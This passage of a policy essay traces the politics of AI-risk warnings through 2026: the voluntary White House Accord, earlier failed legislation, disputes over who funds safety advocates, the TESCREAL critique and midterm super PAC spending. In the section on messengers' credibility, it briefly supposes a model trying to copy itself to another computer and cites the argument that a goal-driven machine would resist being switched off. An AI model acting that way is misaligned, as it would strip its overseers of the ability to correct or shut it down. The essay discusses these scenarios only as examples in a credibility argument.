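President Trump was a larger obstacle. Axios reported in mid-September that he had rejected guardrails on AI, saying that the only one it needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) cites his opposition as a reason consensus was elusive. Executive Order 14409 had also ruled out requiring companies to get a licence before releasing a model. Yet in June, Yeni Şafak reports, his government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. He seems to object to standing rules that would slow the industry, and he has dismissed people who want to slow it as "negative forces".

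### What the Accord requires

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the agreement as voluntary, and *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap* (IANS) reports that it fits on one page. Each company is supposed to put controls on its models, keep its own safety team, have outsiders audit or evaluate its work, and have a board committee check that problems get fixed. The Accord creates no duty that a court or regulator could enforce.

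Trump had rejected guardrails two weeks before the Accord, which is easier to understand as the same policy in writing than as a reversal. AP says he encouraged "self-policing", and *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with companies instead of regulating them.

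Trump also signed an order that day telling federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in official correspondence. In federal letters, the term now covers even software that sorts tax forms. Its use in government documents will therefore show an enormous jump after September 2026, which will be almost useless as a measure of how far the warning has spread.

The companies met officials again on 3 December and set dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), they agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. By then they also "will aim" to have independent board committees review their compliance. Folha de Pernambuco's *Gigantes de IA definem prazos para implementar acordo de segurança* (2026)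 reports that they will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The deadlines make the Accord more than symbolic, because journalists can check in January whether each company has an auditor, but it remains a public statement, the second step of the ladder.

### What explains the Accord

The hack best explains the timing of the 2026 response. It helped turn a specialist argument into news, and participants in Engagious's focus groups found future dangers more plausible after hearing about it. But some of the response was already under way, and the hack may have accelerated it. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's survey of pending legislation, includes a Republican bill on advanced AI from June, the month before the hack. Washington and Beijing agreed in September to a dialogue on superintelligence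 and a channel for AI incidents, but they had resumed official talks on AI in May.

Industry interest best explains the form the Accord took. Amodei had asked for outside evaluators and a slower pace, and the Accord has auditors but no slower pace. Companies could accept auditors, which reassure customers, without slowing down. Some of the men who gave the warning also signed the Accord, so their standing and their interests cannot be separated in this case.

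The companies want different things, and Anthropic asked for more than the Accord. In October it circulated a draft bill that would let the federal government block dangerous releases and would require testing and independent evaluation. The bill would also override certain state laws, although Anthropic had said in June that states should keep full authority in the absence of a strong federal law. Anthropic may want real oversight and think a single federal standard is worth losing some state laws, or it may want to replace several strict regulators with one it helped design. Either motive would be consistent with the assessment of Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, who, according to Yeni Şafak, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill in the House.

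Public pressure was much stronger than in 2023. A September poll by AP and the research centre NORC found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. Crowell & Moring cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres. Because the exit poll's question covered both AI and data centres, its result combines voters who fear extinction with voters who fear higher electricity bills. The ballot measures suggest that the second group is large.

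Legislators have responded faster to AI's effect on household electricity bills than to the risk of extinction. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bipartisan bill that would, among other things, protect households from the costs of powering data centres. The bills on superintelligence have made no comparable progress. Democrats won both houses of Congress that month, but AP reported on 4 December that lawmakers had no clear consensus on the core of a safety law and disagreed even about whether federal rules should override state ones. That week, five months after the hack, Sanders called for treating AI development as a national emergency. He still relied on the standing of experts, telling the Senate that "many of the most knowledgeable people in the world" say it can't be controlled.

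AP also reports that hearings about Nvidia that week added to the sense of urgency. The hearings concerned whether powerful chips could have reached Beijing, an espionage concern that has little to do with machines escaping control. If Congress passes an AI law in 2027, its supporters may vote for it because of worries about chips, children, jobs or electricity, and a later historian could easily credit the scientists who warned about extinction instead.

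### Warnings without laws, and laws without the warning

Before 2023, warnings from prominent people had often failed to produce rules. A 2016 report from Obama's White House discussed whether machines might escape human control and concluded that this possibility should have "little impact on current policy". In 2017 Musk told American governors that AI threatened civilisation. Officials had heard the argument but thought it was about the distant future, and no event had yet suggested otherwise.

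California came much closer to a binding rule. Its legislature passed Senate Bill 1047 in 2024, and *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) describes the bill as aimed largely at existential risk. Hinton and Bengio supported the bill, while several large companies opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them. A year later he signed Senate Bill 53, which relies mainly on disclosure and requires less of the companies. The scientists' standing may have helped get the first bill through the legislature, but it didn't persuade Newsom to sign it.

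The European Union's AI Act became binding law after the warnings of 2023, but the Commission had proposed it in 2021. Negotiators were already working on the text when von der Leyen quoted the extinction statement, and Mangin, in *Ursula von der Leyen announces forthcoming initiative*, notes that their next session was due on 2 October. Most of the Act covers uses of AI such as hiring and policing. Negotiators added duties for the most capable general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared. The warnings might deserve some credit for those duties, but the Act as a whole would almost certainly have passed without them.

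Labour won Britain's 2024 election after promising binding rules for the most powerful AI models, but it had not introduced them a year later, when Ritchie and colleagues published their history. A manifesto promise is a greater achievement than a meeting with a minister, but the government has postponed this one just as easily.

### Comparing the cases

The episodes differ in ways that help to separate some of the explanations.

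| Episode | Eminent messengers | Visible event | Heads of leading AI companies | Public salience | Main government response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014–2018 | Hawking, Gates, Musk | AlphaGo beats a Go champion | Little involved or divided | Low | Reports that set the issue aside |
| 2023 | Hinton, Bengio | ChatGPT | Signed the warning | Low | Declaration, testing institutes, a US order later revoked |
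| October 2025 | Hinton, Bengio and many people outside AI | None comparable | Did not sign | Low | No new policy in the following months |
| 2026 | Hinton, company heads, employees | Attack on Hugging Face | Gave the warning and signed the Accord | High, much of it about data centres | Voluntary Accord and several bills |

Every case in the table had eminent messengers, but government responses ranged from nothing to an international summit. The messengers' standing therefore can't by itself explain why governments acted in some years and not in others. It might still be necessary, since the table has no case of a government acting without it. A hack could have passed as an ordinary security failure if no scientists had been there to interpret it.

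A visible event fits these cases better, although AlphaGo is an awkward one. Its striking win over a Go champion encouraged China to invest in AI, but Western governments did not respond by regulating it. The type of event evidently matters as well as its fame. A minister could try ChatGPT on a speech, and could imagine an attack like the one on Hugging Face hitting a hospital.

The effect of events is difficult to separate from that of industry interest, because the two varied together. In 2023 and 2026 there was a dramatic event and company heads joined the warning, while in October 2025 neither happened. The events may have directly prompted governments to act, or they may have prompted companies to cooperate, which then made it easy for governments to act. Senate Bill 1047 doesn't show which explanation is right, because companies opposed it and there was no new event.

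The next Congress could provide a better test, since the hack will still be recent, the public alarmed and the companies divided over binding rules. Nat Purser, whose institute wants compulsory audits, told AP that she is more hopeful than a year ago because the public is engaged and states are passing laws. If Congress makes audits compulsory over the companies' objections, public pressure will look more important than it did in 2023 and industry interest less so. If the only bill to pass is one the companies helped to write, that will suggest the opposite. Trump could veto either bill, and no AI safety bill has come near the two-thirds of both houses needed to override him.

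## Disputes over the messengers' money, motives and politics

People who reject warnings about superintelligence often attack whoever gives them, asking who pays the speaker or what movement the speaker comes from. How relevant these attacks are depends on what the speaker wants the audience to take on trust.

If a researcher at an AI company says that an unreleased model tried to copy itself to another computer, outsiders have only the researcher's word for it, so it matters who pays the researcher's salary. But if the same researcher argues that a machine with almost any goal has a reason to stop people switching it off, listeners can check the reasoning themselves. The salary doesn't affect whether the argument is sound, but it is still worth knowing about, because a paid speaker may leave out the best objections.

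Even a successful attack on a speaker's credibility only cancels the support their warning gave. A listener who had raised their estimate of the risk from 5% to 17% because of the warning should return to 5%, not drop to zero.

### Who pays the advisers

In October 2023, Politico reported in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had effectively created in 2022. A 1970 law allows nonprofits to pay for such fellows.

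The placements are well documented. Chuck Schumer relied on three senators for AI legislation, and each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing licences for companies that build advanced AI, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI. Open Philanthropy also gave the think tank RAND more than $15 million that spring for work on AI and biosecurity. RAND's head, Jason Matheny, had once complained on Felicifia that Yudkowsky's essays were too informal to forward, and by September he was also a trustee of Anthropic.

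Politico had much less evidence about what the fellows did. It reported that they appeared to be helping write AI bills, citing photographs of two fellows at a Senate forum and an Open Philanthropy web page that listed "drafting legislation" among their duties. It did not identify any clause a fellow wrote or any vote a fellow changed. Senator Todd Young's office said its fellow worked mainly on biotechnology. Blumenthal's office would not say whether his fellow was working on licensing.

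Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that the network would steer lawmakers away from harms such as bias and misinformation. Tim Stretton, of a group that monitors Congress, saw a conflict of interest in the AI industry "inserting its staffers into Congress". Stretton's wording conflates a foundation with the industry, and fundsforNGOs reports that Horizon says it takes no corporate money. But the foundation, Open Philanthropy, did have ties to the industry. Its main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic, and the foundation's former chief executive had married Anthropic's president. Moskovitz promised to put any returns from Anthropic into his philanthropic work.

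Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the programme did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks or direct fellows to particular offices. But a 2022 Open Philanthropy document said the fellowship would consider people who shared the funder's interest in global catastrophic risks, though it also said it valued ideological diversity. Zwetsloot said Horizon had since become independent, but did not answer when Politico asked how much of its money still came from Open Philanthropy. Grantable's list of grants, *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, shows $11.8 million in 2023 from Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and his wife. This was far more than any other grant listed for that year.

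The critics' best point was about disclosure. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of where the fellows came from. Senators can allow for a funder's views only if they know who the funder is. One case in the report did involve secrecy. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott of RAND circulated a licensing proposal and asked recipients to keep it and his name off the public internet. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers of both parties. RAND replied that the document was not final and that funders could not influence its analysis. Despite the secrecy, the staffers could read the proposal and work out who would need a licence. They needed to trust Alstott only on matters they couldn't check, such as how soon dangerous systems might arrive.

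Later accounts were cruder. Lazzaro (2023) wrote in Fortune that Open Philanthropy was "covertly" wielding influence, although Politico had found many of the fellows listed on Horizon's own website. The Daily Caller News Foundation called the funder "left-wing billionaire-backed", but two of Schumer's three senators with fellows were Republicans.

Journalists found similar links in Britain. By September 2023 Rishi Sunak had set up an AI taskforce, and three of its four newest partner organisations had money from donors linked to effective altruism. The taskforce's chairman, Ian Hogarth, had invested in Anthropic. The government disputed that the movement influenced its policy. Haydn Belfield, an effective altruist, said that groups like his had petitioned governments for years and that he wasn't sure they had got any better at it. In March 2023 a government white paper had treated existential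 risk as high in impact but low in probability. ChatGPT had already been out for four months by then, so its release alone can't explain why the government's tone changed afterwards. The statement on extinction, Hogarth's appointment and Sunak's meeting with company heads all came between March and September, and the dates don't show which of them mattered.

### Warnings as advertising or regulatory capture

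A second charge is that AI companies warn of catastrophe for their own benefit. The warnings may advertise how powerful their products are or lead to regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it.

Raji argued that a licensing regime would entrench the few companies that could cope with it. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, replied that rules for the most powerful models would burden companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic but not smaller developers. Suppose that complying with a licence costs $20 million a year. That is 2% of a $1 billion annual budget, but 40% of a $50 million one. If the law exempts less powerful systems, the smaller company pays nothing until it tries to catch up with the leaders, when it must pay the full amount. Licensing could therefore spare most start-ups, as Levine argued, and still protect the leaders from the few that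 might challenge them, as Raji argued.

The two companies that critics expected to gain from licensing rules disagreed about them. OpenAI's Sam Altman urged Congress to require licences, but Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark opposed them in June 2023 because licensing "looks like picking winners". If the companies were warning about AI in order to win such rules, one would expect both to support them.

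Lobbying disclosures help little here, because American companies have to list the bills they lobbied on but not which side they took. Political donations are more revealing. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a network of political committees that wants light federal regulation. This is hard to reconcile with a plan to frighten Congress into strict licensing, though a large company could also profit from one light federal rule in place of many state laws. Anthropic has backed the opposite side, which fits its warnings. Its donations are consistent with sincere concern, since the rules would bind Anthropic too, but also with wanting rules that its rivals would find harder to meet.

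The advertising theory does not fit well with how companies usually behave. Swoboda and colleagues point out that executives in the tobacco and energy industries typically played down the dangers of their products. They also cite a 2024 complaint in which whistleblowers accused OpenAI of using restrictive agreements to stop employees from alerting regulators to safety risks. A company that thought danger was good publicity would have less reason to silence the people describing it, though it might still want to control which dangers the public heard about.

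Neither theory explains where the warning came from. I. J. Good and Vernor Vinge had no AI product to sell, and Yudkowsky co-founded his institute fifteen years before OpenAI existed. Many later messengers, such as Lord Browne, had no AI company to promote either. Few of them are entirely free of self-interest, since nonprofits need donors and authors sell books. But several want governments to prohibit superintelligence, which is an unlikely way to promote it. Self-interest is a good reason to discount what executives say about their own products, but a poor explanation of why so many other people are worried.

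### TESCREAL and the argument from origins

Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres have attacked the movement's ideas rather than its income. Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven related movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, the view that what matters most morally about our actions is their effect on the far future. Gebru and Torres link these movements to eugenics, racism and Christian ideas about the end of the world.

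*On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (Häggström, 2024) describes and criticises Torres's argument. Häggström is a mathematician whose own work is mostly on the safety side. By his account, Torres argues that people who warn about superintelligence and people who want to build it as fast as possible have the same intellectual ancestors. Torres concludes that those who now call for a slowdown can't be trusted, because they will join the race as soon as they believe someone has made superintelligence safe. Torres also regards superintelligence as an inherently Western and colonial project, and so thinks even a technically safe version would be bad.

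The claim about ancestry is largely right. Bostrom and Yudkowsky were both on the Extropians list, and the Singularity Institute's first stated purpose was to create a self-improving AI. Torres's prediction also has some support. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence called for a prohibition to last only until there was scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. Häggström concedes that the heads of the leading laboratories sign warnings and then race ahead, and that many safety researchers avoided talk of slowing down until recently.

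But the prediction covers only some of the messengers. Norbert Wiener warned about machines' objectives in 1960, and Steve Bannon and Susan Rice are very unlikely to have signed the 2025 statement out of loyalty to the Extropians. An idea's origins also don't show whether a capable machine would resist correction. They are more relevant to whether a government should let people from these movements decide when superintelligence has become safe enough to build.

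Häggström accuses Gebru and Torres of quoting Geoffrey Hinton deceptively. Hinton had said that he considered replacement by a superior intelligence a more serious threat than bias and discrimination, and added that these were happening now and needed urgent attention. Häggström says Gebru and Torres cut the quote off before Hinton's remark about urgency.

He then does something similar to what he criticises by looking for psychological reasons why AI ethics researchers doubt existential risk, since they seldom give what he considers good arguments against it. He suggests that some have mocked science fiction so often that they have come to believe the risk is silly, while others see every problem as a conflict between privileged and marginalised groups and so struggle with a danger that would kill everyone. He labels this speculation. It has the same weakness as the argument from origins,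 because a critic may have a bad reason for doubting the risk and still be right. His criticism of his own side is more useful. He has become less keen on appealing to future generations in public, because the listener's own life is at stake and talk of the distant future makes the danger seem less urgent.

### Whether distant risks crowd out present ones

AI ethics researchers complain more often that talk of extinction takes attention and money from people AI is already harming. Häggström expected safety researchers to make the reverse complaint, but found that nearly all demands for the other side to step back came from ethics researchers. He based this on his impression of the literature rather than a count.

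He describes the problem using two neighbouring fields, where *A* is the attention paid to safety, *B* is the attention paid to ethics, and *C* is their total. Since *B* = *C* − *A*, ethics loses attention only if safety gains more than the total does. Suppose newspapers print 100 articles a month on AI's dangers, 20 about safety and 80 about ethics. If safety rises to 40 and the total stays at 100, ethics falls to 60. If the alarm also raises the total to 130, ethics rises to 90, though its share falls from 80% to 69%. Researchers who compare shares could then disagree with those who count articles about whether ethics had suffered.

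The available evidence is mostly about total attention and resources. Häggström cites a study by Erich Grunewald, published on LessWrong, which found that both grew for AI ethics in 2023 after the public letters on extinction. But ChatGPT was drawing attention to every AI problem in those months, so they might have grown even more without the letters. An experiment by Daniel Friedrich, which avoids this difficulty, found that people who had first read about AI safety concerns were more supportive of work on ethics problems. This goes slightly further than Hoes and Gilardi's finding that extinction headlines did not distract readers.

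Legislatures have less room for new topics than newspapers or readers do. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who co-wrote the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told Politico that Congress might give technology "one shot" before losing interest. In response, Swoboda and colleagues cite politicians who worked on present harms during the debate on extinction. Gavin Newsom signed bills on deepfakes, and Biden's executive order covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. They admit some trade-offs. For example, removing biased and toxic material from training data helps with present harms but may do nothing about loss of control.

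AI ethics and AI safety researchers could also work together. In a televised debate in 2023, the ethics-minded researcher Melanie Mitchell joined Yann LeCun, who opposes slowing AI down, against Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark. Häggström thinks this was the wrong alliance, because ethics and safety researchers both want companies to proceed more carefully. American politics has since moved somewhat towards the alliance he prefers. In 2026 the same pro-regulation committees supported both Scott Wiener, who wrote California's Senate Bill 53, and Manny Rutinel, who helped write Colorado's law on discrimination by AI systems.

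### How AI becomes a party issue

"Doomer" is a common label for people who warn about extinction. The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* applied it to "new age ideologues" who believe that AI will become conscious and wipe out humanity. The usual argument requires AI to be able to plan but not to be conscious, so the article's version is easier to mock. The label also covers both Yudkowsky and a researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 10%.

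Both left-leaning and right-leaning outlets have attacked the messengers, and neither party has yet adopted the warning as its own position. In *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2026), Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff studied how this can change. They surveyed 129 state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022 and followed four AI laws through the legislatures of Idaho, Illinois and Colorado.

In the survey, 65% of the legislators who replied wanted to start regulating AI at once, with no significant difference between the parties. Social and ethical risks were a major concern for 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans. The parties differed more over methods, with 67% of Democrats but only 38% of Republicans preferring formal regulation. Only about 2% of the legislators replied, including roughly 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans. With groups that small, the true level of concern could be anywhere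 from about 10 points higher among Republicans to 22 points higher among Democrats, so the survey can't show that the parties were equally worried.

The four laws suggest what turns AI into a party issue.

| Law | Main dispute | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho 2019, risk scores for defendants awaiting trial | Bias at first, then secrecy | Unanimous |
| Illinois 2019, AI in job interviews; amended 2021 | Consent in 2019, reporting applicants' race in 2021 | Bipartisan, then some Republican opposition |
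| Colorado 2021, insurance pricing | Racial discrimination | Party line |
| Colorado 2022, facial recognition | Several risks, including discrimination | Some Republican support |

In Idaho, the Republican sponsor first raised concerns about racial bias and met resistance. He then argued instead that nobody could see how the software reached its scores, dropped a requirement to prove the software free of bias, and won every vote. Jacobson and colleagues conclude that legislators cooperate more easily when AI seems to create a new problem than when it revives an old dispute between the parties. They call choosing a friendlier policy area "subsystem shopping".

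No academics testified on Colorado's insurance bill, which set insurers against civil rights and consumer groups. A year later, six academics supported the state's bill to restrict facial recognition, and some Republicans voted for it. When asked which of seven groups they should listen to on AI's ethical effects, legislators of both parties ranked academics second on average, but Republicans ranked private companies much higher than Democrats did. The two Colorado bills also differed in subject and in which businesses opposed them, so the academics may not have changed any votes.

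The American Bail Coalition, a trade group for bail insurers, helped draft Idaho's bill. Its members stood to lose business if courts used software to release more defendants without bail. Legislators could still judge for themselves whether the public should see how such software works.

None of these laws concerned superintelligence, and all came before ChatGPT. If the pattern holds, a warning about machines escaping control should divide the parties less than one about racial bias, because loss of control is a new problem. The remedies could still divide them, since a new federal department or a ban would be formal regulation, which far fewer Republicans than Democrats in the survey preferred.

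### Money in the 2026 midterms

Two networks of political committees fought over AI regulation in the 2026 elections. The table uses post-election figures from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026).

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Backers | Marc Andreessen and other technology investors and executives | Anthropic, Dario Amodei and other safety advocates |
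| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates elected | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |

The Leading the Future and Public First networks have both supported Democrats and Republicans, and Leading the Future has a separate arm for each party. Leading the Future's biggest donors favor one party more clearly. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave $116 million over the election cycle, mainly to Republicans, while many Democrats campaigned against the technology industry.

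Both sides claimed victory. Public First's co-founder Brad Carson called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", and most of the Republicans that the AI committees had backed lost, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Leading the Future had the better record overall because it supported many candidates in safe seats. Neither record measures influence, because other factors also affected the races. Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina lost after two committees in or close to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million backing her, as UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports, but Democrats were winning across the country that night.

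The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who had written the state's AI law, and Public First spent $15 million supporting him. Bores lost despite having almost twice as much AI money behind him, though voters may have had many other reasons to prefer his opponent.

The spending makes it harder for either side to accuse the other of serving technology donors. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises an Intercept analysis that found Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies. A watchdog group alleges that this breaks disclosure rules. Public First receives money from a company that its proposed rules would affect. Some donors have also grown more cautious. Brockman backed out of giving a further $25 million in September, according to the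 Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*.

### Whether the attacks damage credibility

Little research has measured the effect of the many accusations made in these disputes. Jacobson and colleagues asked legislators whom they should listen to, but not whether an attack had changed their minds about anyone. Politico reported on fellows without surveying congressional staff before and after publication. The closest evidence comes from climate research, where Attari and colleagues found that a large carbon footprint made a researcher less credible. A safety researcher whose funder has invested in an AI company might lose credibility similarly, but taking a grant from an investor is a less obvious contradiction than flying while telling others not to.

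Events provide only weak evidence. Horizon still had support from at least one large mainstream foundation after the 2023 articles: the Packard Foundation gave it $75,000 in 2024. After losing, Bores, a state legislator, said that the campaign against him "really served to elevate the issue of AI". He had an obvious reason to say so, but the campaign did bring national attention to him and his AI law.
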